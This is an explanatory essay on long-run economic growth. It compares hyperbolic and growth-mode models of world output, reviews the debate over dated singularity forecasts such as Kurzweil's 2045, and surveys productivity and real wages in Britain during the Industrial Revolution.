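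Economists have also found that research in the United States yields less than it used to for the same effort. Growth can still accelerate if a richer economy pays for enough extra research, and Roodman's illustrative economy explodes even though each advance makes the next one harder. His fit to the whole record suggests that a given investment in innovation produced about the same improvement throughout history. But the fit assumes one set of parameter values for all twelve thousand years, so it can hide a recent decline.

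The argument depends on whether every input responds to output. Population no longer responds as it once did. With the values in Roodman's illustrative economy, this alone would not stop the acceleration, because people's skills would still increase as output grew. If skills also stopped responding, growth would settle at a steady rate. Better education can substitute for population growth for a while, but people cannot spend ever more of their lives in school. A substitute for skilled workers that the economy could produce in any quantity would restore the feedback loop, and Roodman names AI as the most plausible cause of a new acceleration. His growth record contains no evidence on whether AI will cause one.

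### Output per person doesn't fit

The equation fits living standards less well. Roodman fitted it to output per person for the world and for France. He used France to represent the leading economies because its records are long and it was fairly close to the frontier in both Roman and modern times. Income barely changed for thousands of years and then rose suddenly. To match that rise, the equation needs a scale exponent of 1.70 for the world and 0.95 for France, but exponents that high make growth accelerate too strongly to reproduce the long flat stretch. In both cases the median simulated history, starting in 10,000 BCE, explodes by 6600 BCE.

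This failure arises because a single equation for income per person leaves out how a society reinvests its total output, and how a large part of any gain once went into feeding more people. A model with separate equations for population and technology could produce a long period of stable incomes followed by a takeoff.

The dates don't agree either. Starting from 2019, the median explosion date is 2028 for world output per person, 2047 for total output, 2065 for French output per person and 2175 for population. Yet Roodman's analysis of economies with several inputs shows that when one input goes to infinity, the others must explode or collapse at the same moment. The spread of almost 150 years suggests that the equations capture different parts of a process that none of them describes properly. The population fit also gives a scale exponent of 0.56, about half what Kremer found with much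 the same data and a different statistical method.

### Explosion or collapse

Roodman expects delays, changing investment choices and physical limits to prevent infinite output. Delays are the weakest of these restraints. They matter little when growth is 1% a year and a great deal when it is 1% an hour, but they still leave room for an enormous economy. The fitted curve passes $500 trillion, ten times the world output of 2007, in 2037, before it becomes infinite.

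Investment is harder to predict, since people who expected a radical change might save more to profit from it, or consume more because they thought they would be rich. Physical limits are more certain, because production needs usable energy, and the sun and the Earth's interior supply it at a finite rate. In Roodman's simulation with a resource that can run out, the stock at first renewed itself faster than production used it, so the takeoff came about a thousand years earlier, and the collapse followed.

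He isn't forecasting that collapse, since people would presumably react before the end. He concludes more broadly from the infinities that the human economy is unstable. He illustrates this with another simulation, in which two economies begin with the same population but one has 0.3% more technology, capital and skills. That one grows slowly for thousands of years and explodes around 1800, while the other sinks into permanent poverty. In both, the feedback that drives growth also magnifies decline, because a smaller economy can replace less of what it loses.

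Roodman therefore takes the long record as a reason to consider a wider range of futures, including both acceleration and collapse. Acceleration has more support because it appears in the data, at least until the 1970s, while the collapse comes from simulations whose values he chose to illustrate a possibility. World output sometimes falls in his series, but never by more than a few percent from one data point to the next.

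## Reading the same history as a few separate jumps in growth

Roodman's curve was too low for the nineteenth century and too high for recent decades, so perhaps no single curve fits the whole record. Another reading is that the economy grew at a roughly constant rate for very long periods, and a few rare events each moved it to a much faster rate. The economist Robin Hanson has developed this idea in the most detail. His equations never reach infinity, but they led him to forecast an economy that doubles every two weeks.

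### Hunting, farming and industry

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, modelled world output as the sum of several economies growing side by side, each at its own constant rate. He called them growth modes. (He kept revising the paper until the end of 2000, and the figures here come from the version of May that year.)

A fast growth mode that starts very small has no visible effect for a long time. Suppose an old economy of size 1,000 doubles every 900 years, and a new one of size 1 doubles every 15 years. Total output at first grows by less than 0.1% a year. The growth rate is only 0.2% after 75 years, but it reaches 2.3% after 150 years and 4.6% after 225, close to its ceiling of 4.7%. Growth speeds up only while the new economy is overtaking the old one.

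Hanson fitted four modes to 54 estimates of world output going back to two million BCE.

| Mode | Doubling time | When it became the largest |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | From the start of the data |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 |

The four modes had an average error of 1.8%. The best hyperbola had an average error of 10% and went to infinity in 2004. The comparison favors the modes, though, because they have eight adjustable numbers (a size and a growth rate for each mode), while a hyperbola has at most three.

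The mode with the 58-year doubling time does not correspond to any obvious kind of economy. Hanson suspected that it appeared only because the changeover to industry was more gradual than a simple sum allows. He therefore tried a more flexible way of combining an old mode x with a new mode y:

total output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, the total is again the sum of the two modes. In general, the total's growth rate is an average of the two modes' rates, weighted by x^a and y^a. When a is large, the weight shifts abruptly to the bigger mode, as if the new one replaced the old, but when a is close to zero it shifts slowly, as if each mode made the other more productive.

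Hanson preferred this formula, which needed only three modes and reduced the average error slightly, to 1.7%. The fitted value of a was 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, which makes sense because the two competed for land and labour. For the change from farming to industry it was only 0.094. In this fit, farming doubled every 909 years and industry every 6.3 years, but the changeover was so slow that industry would not become the larger part of the economy until 2020.

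### A doubling time of two weeks

In the three-mode version, each mode grew well over a hundred times faster than the one before. To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumed that a new jump would resemble an old one. He divided industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of the earlier ratios and got 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. The four-mode version gave a much wider range, from under three weeks to four years.

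The timing of the next mode was less clear. If industry lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming had, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Another way of counting the doublings gave 2067 and 2075. In one illustration the new mode became noticeable in 2041, and over the next six years the economy grew by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years.

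Although the doubling times agree closely, they come from very few cases. Only two of the three ratios compare one human economy with another. The third compares hunting with the growth of animal brains, which doubled in maximum size about every 34 million years. Hanson's estimates also changed. In a June 1998 message, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he expected a doubling time between one month and four years. The abstract of his final version says that the record "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days. In 2008, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he estimated a week to a month, reasoning that past jumps had multiplied growth by 60 to 250. Dividing today's doubling time of about 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. To get a week to a month, one has to start from the 6.3-year doubling time, a rate of growth the world economy has never reached.

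Hanson tested his method by fitting it only to data up to 1900. The four-mode version predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and in his series it grew 37-fold. The three-mode version predicted only 22-fold growth, because it put the changeover to industry around 2060. The four-mode result is respectable, but industrial growth was already well under way by 1900, so the test shows that the method could project a mode that had started, which is much easier than predicting one that hasn't.

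Later data count against the version Hanson preferred. Its fitted values imply world growth of about 3.7% a year in 1950, 5.1% in 2000 and 5.7% in 2020, but actual growth fell from 4.7% in the 1950s to 3.6% in the 2010s. Part of the gap comes from Hanson's data, which he took from DeLong. DeLong added a fourfold increase between 1800 and 2000 to allow for better and more varied goods, as Roodman notes. That adds about 0.7 percentage points a year, too little to close the gap. The simple sum fits better because its industrial mode grows at a steady 4.7%, but it is also the version that allows a next doubling time as long as four years.

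### Where the early numbers come from

Both readings depend on estimates of world population and output for periods when nobody measured either. Kremer and Roodman took most of their early population figures from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). Hanson used the same figures, which he took from DeLong.

In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021), the economic historian Timothy Guinnane examines how McEvedy and Jones made their population estimates. He concludes that for most countries the figures before 1500 are little more than guesses, as are many later ones. McEvedy and Jones joked that they had occasionally made figures up. They frequently inferred a region's population from their view of its economy, so anyone who uses the populations to measure economic growth is partly measuring McEvedy and Jones's assumptions.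 They also rounded heavily, which produces errors that standard statistical corrections don't handle well.

Other sources offer little independent confirmation. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) compares six long-run datasets and describes the method behind all of them as "educated guess-work". Published world totals rarely differ by more than 30%, which Roodman attributes partly to authors copying and adjusting one another's numbers.

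Hanson's hunting mode has the weakest support. Before 10,000 BCE, it rests on two population estimates, about ten thousand people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BCE. The first comes from genetic evidence, which measures the breeding group that people today descend from and can miss others alive at the time. The second appears to be an arithmetic mistake. Roodman multiplied the original source's figures for inhabited area and population density and got 9.65 million, more than twice the usual estimate for 10,000 BCE. Its author readily agreed that there was probably an error. With the corrected number, the population would have shrunk over the following 740,000 years, and the constant doubling time of 230,000 years would have no support.

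The smooth curve has a similar weak point in its estimate for the year 1. In Roodman's series, world output grew by 0.039% a year from 10,000 BCE until then and by 0.084% a year from then until 1500, so the growth rate roughly doubled within the farming era. But he uses an error range of 75% in either direction for population in the year 1. If there were 75% more people and the other figures are right, the two growth rates become 0.045% and 0.046%, and the acceleration almost disappears. An error in the opposite direction would make it stronger. Roodman checked the early data by moving all the old figures up or down together, which can't reveal an error in a single year.

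Even without these figures, the record still shows that the population grew very slowly before farming, faster on average during the farming era, and much faster after 1500. Both a smooth growth law and a few separate jumps fit this pattern.

### A regression that stops in 1700

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel examined whether growth had been accelerating all along or had changed once, around the Industrial Revolution. He found that Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE seem to trace back to a single speculative paragraph in an older book.

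Garfinkel then took the figures at face value and fitted the growth equation to population data that stop in 1700. The scale exponent was between about −0.2 and 0.5, which is consistent with plain exponential growth but not with Kremer's value of about 1. When he extended the data step by step, the exponent did not become clearly positive until about 1750. It became positive earlier if he gave longer intervals more weight, but mostly because of one interval, from 10,000 to 5000 BCE, when farming was beginning.

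Stopping early matters because a single jump in growth can look like a smooth law. In a world with no growth until 1700 and a steady 2% afterwards, size would have no effect on growth. A regression over its whole history would still give a positive exponent, because the economy is both larger and faster-growing at the end. So a good fit to all twelve thousand years can't show which reading is right.

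Garfinkel also looked at newer archaeological evidence. Researchers use radiocarbon dates to count remains, such as charcoal and human bones, from each period, and treat the count as a rough guide to population. Many of the resulting curves show a burst of growth, which the researchers often link to the start of intensive farming in that region, followed by a level or falling population. This looks more like a jump than a steady acceleration. But when people change how they live, they also leave different remains, so the counts may be least reliable during these bursts. Garfinkel put the chance that the counts provide almost no evidence about the dispute at about one in three.

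In comments on Garfinkel's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for the year 1 were probably too poor to show acceleration, but he thought this removed only one piece of evidence. He argued that growth kept rising between 1500 and the twentieth century, where the data are better, and that three constant rates fit that period very badly. He also thought one law with random shocks was simpler than three separate rates with two unexplained breaks.

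Garfinkel answered that a changeover lasting a few centuries need not follow Hanson's formula. Crops from the Americas, such as maize and potatoes, raised populations in Europe and China after 1500, and he thought this was a one-off event that may hide the underlying pattern. He gave more weight than Christiano to historians, most of whom describe the Industrial Revolution as a break. They point to new sources of energy, organised research and different institutions. Christiano objected that a long list of causes makes a sudden break harder to explain, because they would all have to change at about the same time. Garfinkel thought that some of the causes had set off others, although he admitted that historical accounts of how this happened were never fully satisfying.

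### Is B above zero?

Roodman objected to Garfinkel's definition of the hypothesis as a growth rate proportional to the size of the economy, which means B = 1. Any positive B leads to a singularity, including Roodman's estimate of 0.55, so rejecting a value of 1 shows only that Kremer's (1993) version is wrong.

Garfinkel called this "a completely valid criticism". He had started by testing B = 1 and had only partly rewritten the essay to address B above zero. He said that with accurate data, he would want the exponent before 1700 not to fall significantly below 0.5. His rough interval of −0.2 to 0.5 is inconclusive because it includes zero, stops just short of Roodman's value, and rests mostly on guesses. The premodern record is strong evidence against Kremer's exponent but only weak evidence about smaller ones.

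Roodman also conceded that output in 1820 was surprisingly high under his own model and that growth may be best seen as episodic. But he thought a simple theory of the episodes was still lacking. Taken literally, Hanson's equation means that the seeds of every economic revolution already existed two million years ago and have been growing ever since. Garfinkel pointed to existing two-sector models, in which industry overtakes farming once technology has advanced far enough, though he did not claim that any particular one was right.

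### Steady growth since the mid-twentieth century

Growth stopped accelerating around the middle of the twentieth century. This fits a smooth law only if something has weakened the feedback loop, but if growth comes in separate jumps, it should be constant between them. Christiano agreed that the slowdown fits a constant-rate model more easily.

This modestly supports the jumps reading. The demographic transition is a good reason why a smooth law could have held until then and failed afterwards. Hanson's preferred version, with its slow changeover, doesn't fit the slowdown either. Roodman adds that earlier slowdowns each ended in a burst of innovation, though he does not claim that this one must. AI Impacts, in *Historical economic growth trends*, found it unclear whether a forecaster should give more weight to the long acceleration or to the recent stagnation.

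### Scale alone, or a new cause

Under the smooth law, size alone speeds up growth as long as the feedback loop holds, so a forecast of acceleration doesn't need to name the next invention. If history consists of separate jumps, a forecast of faster growth needs a specific cause. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson notes that one can imagine millions of feedback loops in an economy, yet very few have ever caused a large jump in growth. His candidate for the next jump is machines that replace nearly all human workers, because factories can double their equipment within weeks or months, while people take decades to raise and train.

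The contrast is less sharp if a new mode becomes possible only once the economy reaches a certain size. Hanson suggested this, and also that a larger economy might get more chances to discover a new mode. In either case, scale influences when a jump occurs, but the cause of the jump still determines how large it is.

The philanthropist Holden Karnofsky had cited Roodman's projection in his case for a dramatic century. In *A note on historical economic growth*, he concluded that his argument would be somewhat weaker but would survive if the smooth law turned out to be wrong. The theoretical reasons for expecting automation to raise growth do not depend on ancient population figures, and growth that has already jumped twice might do so again. Even a relatively slow new mode, in which the economy doubled every two years, would make it a million times larger within forty years. Karnofsky acknowledged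 that there is no strong reason to expect future modes to follow the earlier pattern.

Garfinkel agreed that two past jumps make at least one more fairly likely, but they give little indication of when. Two jumps in 12,000 years average one every 6,000 years, which suggests a chance below 2% in the next century. Christiano preferred to count in doublings of output. There have been about fifteen since 10,000 BCE, and at 3% growth the next century would contain just over four more, which raises the chance to roughly 45%. Both estimates rest on the same two jumps, so neither deserves much confidence, but the choice between counting in years and counting in doublings matters more here than whether growth followed a smooth law or came in jumps.

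### Data that could separate the two readings

Better population figures for the farming era would help most, provided researchers did not derive them from assumptions about the economy. The smooth law predicts that growth rose between 5000 BCE and 1500 as population rose, while the account based on separate jumps predicts no lasting increase. An estimate for the year 1 accurate to within about 25% would be a large improvement, since an error of that size would not remove the acceleration in Roodman's series.

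Regions that had little contact before 1500 could serve as separate tests. Roodman considered using them, but the series for the Americas was too short and uncertain, and Eurasia makes up so much of the world total that studying it alone changes little. Christiano thought that China's long population record was the only existing dataset likely to provide evidence on its own, and he expected a smooth law with realistic noise to fit it. He also accepted that zero population growth before farming, rather than slow growth, would weaken the case for continuous acceleration.

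A future acceleration would also help distinguish separate jumps from a smooth law. On Hanson's account, the new mode should start as a small part of the economy, already growing at its own fast rate well before total growth rises. He found a possible precedent in scientific journals, whose number has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took around a century to double. If growth instead picked up across the economy without a fast-growing part appearing first, that would favour the smooth law.

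## Kurzweil's 2045 and other dated forecasts of a technological singularity

Hanson suggested that the next jump in growth might come from machines that can do nearly all human work. Other writers had been predicting dates for such machines since the 1960s, usually by extrapolating the power of computers or the shrinking gaps between important events in history, rather than growth records.

### From Good's twentieth century to Kurzweil's 2045

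Good made his argument about machines that design better machines in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He thought people would more likely than not build the first such machine within the twentieth century, but they didn't.

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge quoted that forecast in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and gave his own. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He named specific years because a critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years.

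Vinge observed that people can test ideas in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. He expected a superhuman intelligence to bring a similar speed-up, partly by creating still more intelligent successors on ever shorter timescales. This intelligence might be an AI, a computer network together with its users, a person closely linked to a machine, or a biologically enhanced human.

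Vinge also described how the forecast could fail. If brains compute far more than most researchers believed, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work. No such leveling off has appeared, since computing has continued to get cheaper. He thought the idea of a singularity would become commonplace as the event approached, but that the event might still come as a great surprise.

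*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, quotes Kurzweil as saying that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything a human can, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. He bases this on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that information technology improves exponentially because a new method takes over whenever an old one reaches its limits. Cheap computing and a detailed understanding of the brain would then make human-level AI possible. He published the forecast in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

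### The falling price of computation

Kurzweil's main evidence is that the number of calculations per second a constant dollar buys has, by his figures, grown at least exponentially for over a century. The trend is older than Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Engineers were already shrinking vacuum tubes in the 1950s, and when they could shrink them no further, transistors and then integrated circuits continued the trend.

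Kurzweil needs a threshold to turn the trend into a date. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), he estimated that reproducing the functions of a human brain takes between 10^14 and 10^16 calculations per second. This hundredfold range is fewer than seven doublings, so if computing power per dollar doubles every year, the choice between the two estimates moves the date by less than seven years.

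The threshold for 2045 is more arbitrary. Kurzweil chose a billionfold increase in intelligence, and a millionfold increase would come ten doublings earlier. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis made a related objection to Kurzweil's "knee", the point where an exponential curve becomes explosive. An exponential has the same shape everywhere, and the apparent knee moves when the vertical scale of the graph changes. Kurzweil answers that equal percentage growth can have very unequal effects. When the early internet grew from 10,000 to 80,000 nodes, only a few thousand scientists cared, but the same eightfold growth from 10 million nodes changed far more. This reply is fair, but it makes the date depend on a judgement about effects, which cannot be read from the curve.

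Modis's larger objection is that natural growth always follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he argued from past cases that once growth starts to look explosive, the quantity that is growing can increase at most another fourteenfold. In a reply printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil agreed that each method of computing follows an S-curve, but said that a series of them can keep up exponential growth. He calculated from the physical limits of computation that computing could still improve by a factor of trillions. Modis thinks the series must itself form a larger S-curve.

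Both therefore accept that there is a ceiling but disagree about how high it is. Modis has tended to set ceilings too low. He thought American internet use had stopped growing at 72% of the population, but it has since passed 90%. His ceiling for world population was 9 billion, which is below the UN's forecast for 2050.

Kurzweil acknowledges that hardware alone does not make a machine intelligent, but he argues that software has improved quickly too. He cites a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for about 43,000. The example is striking, but planning problems are exactly defined, unlike general intelligence.

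### Cheaper computing, ordinary growth

Even if the computing trend continues, output will not necessarily grow faster. Kurzweil says computing has improved several billionfold since he was an undergraduate in the 1960s. Over the same period, income per person in the United States kept growing at roughly 2% a year.

One reason is that a cheaper input raises output roughly in proportion to its share of total spending. Suppose an economy spends 1% of its income on computing, and each dollar buys twice as much computing every year. This adds about 0.7 percentage points to growth every year, so growth doesn't accelerate even when the total improvement reaches a trillionfold. For growth to speed up, computing's share has to rise, for instance because machines take over work that people now do, a case economists have modeled. The share could also fall if people get as much computing as they want.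 Modis expects this, and compares it with the lack of demand for ever faster cars.

Kurzweil doesn't claim that economic output follows the computing trend. Modis fitted an S-curve to US gross domestic product (GDP), the national equivalent of GWP, and predicted that growth would slow from 2013. Kurzweil replied that GDP is not an information technology and has nothing to do with his thesis. His 2045 date is therefore a forecast about intelligence, and anyone who uses it to predict explosive growth has to add an economic argument.

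### Milestones that crowd towards the present

Kurzweil's other evidence is a chart of milestones, from the formation of the Milky Way to the internet. It plots how long ago each one happened against the time until the next, with both axes in powers of ten. The points lie close to a straight line. The gaps shrink over time, for example from about two billion years between the origin of life and the first complex cells to 125 years between the Industrial Revolution and the arrival of cars and radio.

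The data for one version of the chart came from Modis, who had collected 302 events from fifteen timelines and grouped them into 28 milestones. He says only twelve of the timelines were independent. He had added the dates to one himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. One source was a class assignment that a biology professor had put online. According to Modis, Kurzweil then counted an average of these timelines as a further timeline and claimed fifteen independent sources. Kurzweil does not address these problems in his 2012 reply.

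More basically, the choice of milestones can produce the line by itself. Suppose a historian picks events from 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago. The gap after each event is half of its distance from the present, so the points fall on a straight line. A list that starts 10 billion years ago and halves the distance each time gets within five years of the present in about 31 steps, not many more than the 26 in Kurzweil's version of Modis's list. A historian could arrive at such a list just by remembering recent events in more detail than old ones. The blog post *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) argues that the pattern arises automatically when list makers tie their timelines to the present day.

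Modis later raised the same possibility himself. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet, and he wondered whether Thomas Edison, or anyone living a thousand years from now, would agree. If fading memory explains the crowding, a list written in 1900 would have shown events crowding towards that year. People might then feel that change has never been so fast only because they know their own time best.

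Some of the acceleration is surely real, since people change their tools much faster than evolution changes species. But a chart can show the same pattern simply because people remember recent events better than older ones.

The journalist Kevin Drum extended the line on Kurzweil's milestone chart in Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005) and asked why the singularity had not already arrived. Kurzweil answered that nobody can validly extend a line on a chart whose time axis is in powers of ten. He later wrote that these charts were meant only to show that change had accelerated in the past. That is sensible, but it means the milestone charts don't support the 2045 date, which rests on trends in information technology.

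### A hyperbola that ends in 2029

Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-run social change in Moscow, did fit a curve with an end date. In *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (2025), he converted each gap in Modis's list into a rate, by dividing one by the number of years to the next milestone. He found that

milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

where t is the calendar year. This hyperbola accounts for 99.9% of the variation in the logarithm of the rate, compared with 28% for an exponential. Kurzweil calls the acceleration exponential, but an exponential fits his own chart badly.

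Korotayev had long doubted how Modis and others chose and dated their milestones. He began to take the lists seriously when he applied his method to one by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, who had worked independently and from entirely different sources, and got nearly the same curve, with a singularity in 2027.

The close fit is less impressive than it looks. A constant near 2 means each milestone is about half as far from the end date as the one before. In Modis's list, all but the last gap between milestones are between a third and three quarters of the time from the earlier milestone to 2000. Gaps picked at random within that range would give a fit of about 99.8%, because the gaps span eight powers of ten.

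Modis's and Panov's lists produce the same curve even though they disagree about the events. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov has seven, and few of them match. Korotayev infers that a real law lies behind both lists, but the curves may match simply because both lists leave out more events the further back they go.

In *Modelling singularities in macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) propose a mechanism that would produce Korotayev's hyperbola. If new milestones come from combining old ones, the number of possible combinations grows so fast that the rate of new milestones follows this curve. As in Ord's argument about minimum delays, the rate no longer becomes infinite once innovations arrive in separate steps. They also warn against using their fitted values for long-term prediction, and they think Korotayev is wrong to treat this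 as the same process as von Foerster's population growth. Von Foerster's hyperbola describes the number of people, while Korotayev's describes the rate of new milestones, whose total number grows only logarithmically.

Similar calculations have given widely different dates, most of them reported by Korotayev:

| Calculation | Date of the singularity |
|---|---|
| Henry Adams in 1909, two versions | 1921 and 2025 |
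| Sergey Grinchenko in 2001 | 1981 |
| Panov, from his own list | 2004 |
| Modis, exponential fit | about 2022 |
| Korotayev, from Panov's list | 2027 |
| Korotayev, from Modis's list | 2029 |

Panov and Korotayev got dates 23 years apart from essentially the same list, so the method matters as well as the data.

### Explosion or turning point?

Korotayev reads the 2029 date as a sign of a turning point after which change slows down, rather than as the date of an explosion. He thinks the slowing has already begun. He models this on world population, which stopped growing hyperbolically decades before the date when the curve would have reached infinity.

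Modis reached a similar view with an S-curve that shows the rate of change peaking in the 1990s. This curve puts the next milestones in 2033 and 2078, whereas his exponential fit put them in 2009 and 2015. The S-curve fits the past slightly better, but Modis calls this a weak argument.

An S-curve and an exponential are almost identical early on. When growth has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the exponential that matched its early stages overestimates it by a fraction p/(1 − p). That error is only 1% at 1% of the ceiling and 15% at 13% of the ceiling. Many of the milestone dates are uncertain by more than 15%. A hyperbola that bends just before 2029 would likewise match Korotayev's curve for nearly all of the past ten billion years. His evidence for a slowdown therefore has to come from outside the milestone list, mainly from population data and from studies that find slower technical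 and economic progress.

New events may not settle the matter either. In 2012 Modis saw no obvious candidate for the milestone that the exponential trend predicted for 2009, and counted this as evidence against the trend. Someone compiling the list today might well add large language models, but there is no agreed rule for deciding whether they are as important as the Industrial Revolution or only as important as Facebook.

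### Kurzweil's record, and the forecast for 2029

Kurzweil judged about 80% of the predictions he had made for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* to be correct or "essentially correct", according to the news report *ray kurzweil claims 2009 predictions mostly inarguably accurate*. He defended even his predictions about technology that was still rare, such as self-driving cars, by arguing that people had once considered it centuries away.

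Others have scored Kurzweil's predictions lower. When the researcher Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to assess the predictions for 2009, they rated a little over 40% true or weakly true. In a later exercise, volunteers rated more than half of the 2019 predictions false. *Halfway to the Singularity*, a blog essay on the 2005 book, finds Kurzweil better at predicting the direction of change than its timing, and weaker at predicting how readily people adopt an invention. These weaknesses are serious for his singularity forecast because its main claim is a date.

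Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 has a narrow and a broad version. The narrow version, on which he has a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, is that an AI will be able to pass as human by then. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reported objections from neuroscientists and AI researchers that nobody had more than the faintest idea how to build such an AI. As of late 2026, AI systems converse fluently and do expert work in programming and mathematics, so the narrow version looks well within reach. The broad version is an AI that can do everything any human can, including physical work and long projects without supervision. No system meets that standard yet, though three years remain.

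Kurzweil expected progress in AI to come mainly from researchers working out how several hundred regions of the brain operate and copying the principles into computers. Most of it has instead come from training large artificial neural networks on huge amounts of data. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right* credits him with never doubting that computers would become powerful enough for the early ideas about machine learning.

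Vinge's range runs until 2030, so his forecast is also still open. Success by either date would not confirm Kurzweil's forecast for 2045, which requires another enormous increase in computing power and a way for people to merge with the machines.

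## Britain in the Industrial Revolution: slow growth and hard adjustment

Britain was the first country to go through the change from farming to industry, the most recent of Hanson's jumps in growth. Between about 1760 and 1860, it went from a country of farms and cottage workshops to one of factories and steam engines. Yet the economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, finds that output per worker grew by slightly less than 0.4% a year from 1770 to 1830. At that rate, output per worker takes about 180 years to double.

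### How slow the revolution was

Historians have lowered their estimates of how fast Britain grew during the Industrial Revolution. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that output per worker grew by 1.3% a year between 1800 and 1830. From the 1980s Crafts and Knick Harley cut such estimates sharply, largely by giving cotton and other fast-growing industries a weight closer to their real size. In 2015 Stephen Broadberry and colleagues published yearly estimates of output that broadly confirm the lower figures. In *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (2021), Crafts describes a gradual acceleration instead of a "take-off".

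The table gives yearly growth rates from *Engels’ pause* (Allen 2009), which are based mainly on the Crafts-Harley estimates. Productivity here means the part of growth that increases in labour, capital and land do not explain.

| Period | Output per worker | Productivity | Average real wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.19% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.69% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.94% | 0.86% |
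| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 0.89% | 1.61% |

Growth in output per worker quadrupled between the first period and the third, but was still little more than half the rate at which American income per person has grown since 1870. Total output grew faster than output per worker because the population was growing too. Population growth rose from 0.36% a year in 1700–1770 to 1.13% in 1770–1820, so total output grew by roughly 1.4% a year in those fifty years. Between 1830 and 1860 it grew by about 2.5% a year.

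The famous inventions had so little effect on the average because the industries that used them were small. Early in the eighteenth century, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work. By about 1795 machines had cut this to 300 hours, according to Acemoglu and Johnson's *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024). Most of the fall came after 1760, so productivity in spinning rose by about 16% a year for 35 years. But in the early 1780s the cotton industry produced only about 1% of British output. Even if every part of the industry had improved as fast as spinning, it would have added less than 0.2 percentage points to yearly growth. By 1811–1813 cotton's share had reached 7 or 8%.

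Productivity may have started growing long before the factories. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, infer productivity from wages and population. As in Kremer's model, a larger population on the same land means lower wages unless methods improve. In England, plague halved the population after 1300 and wages rose, then fell again as the population recovered. By 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels, so productivity can hardly have changed. Soon afterwards, wages began to rise above the level implied by the old relationship between wages and population.

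From this, Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity began to grow in about 1600, at 2% per decade until 1800 and 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860. These rates depend on the method. Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021) quotes an early version of the paper, which estimated 4% per decade from 1600 to 1810 and a rapid acceleration afterwards. The published estimates adjust for the declining importance of land as steam power spread, and without that adjustment the break around 1810 would be much larger. So part of the disagreement about whether growth jumped is over what counts as productivity.

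### Did workers share in the growth?

In 1845 Friedrich Engels wrote that industrialists were growing rich on the misery of their workers. Allen thinks Engels was largely right, and calls the decades when wages lagged behind output "Engels' pause". In Allen's comparison, output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage (pay adjusted for the cost of living) rose by 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%.

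Crafts recalculated the first of these comparisons and set it beside rival estimates:

| Change from 1780 to 1840 | Increase |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, Allen | 46% |
| Output per worker, Crafts's correction of the same method | 39% |
| Output per worker, Broadberry and colleagues | 38% |
| Real wage, Charles Feinstein | 12% |
| Real wage, Feinstein's pay figures with Allen's prices | 18% |
| Real earnings, Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf | 35% |
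| Real wage, Gregory Clark | 46.5% |

Clark's figures show real wages growing faster than output per worker. Allen rejects Clark's price index and adds that even Clark's series shows a pause in wage growth, though a milder one. Humphries and Weisdorf (2019), in *Unreal wages?*, used payments to workers hired by the year, because daily wages do not show how many days people worked. They conclude that older series understate incomes during the Industrial Revolution. However, if earnings rose partly because people worked more days, a 35% increase in income does not mean they were 35% better off. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either series to Feinstein's, which still shows a gap between growth in output per worker and growth in wages, though a much smaller one than 46% against 12%.

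Historians also disagree about who received the difference. Allen finds that labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to around half by the mid-nineteenth. Crafts finds that it rose slightly, from about 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860. Their results differ because they adjust wages with different prices. Labour's share of income depends on the price of what workers produce, whereas bread prices and rents affect their living standards.

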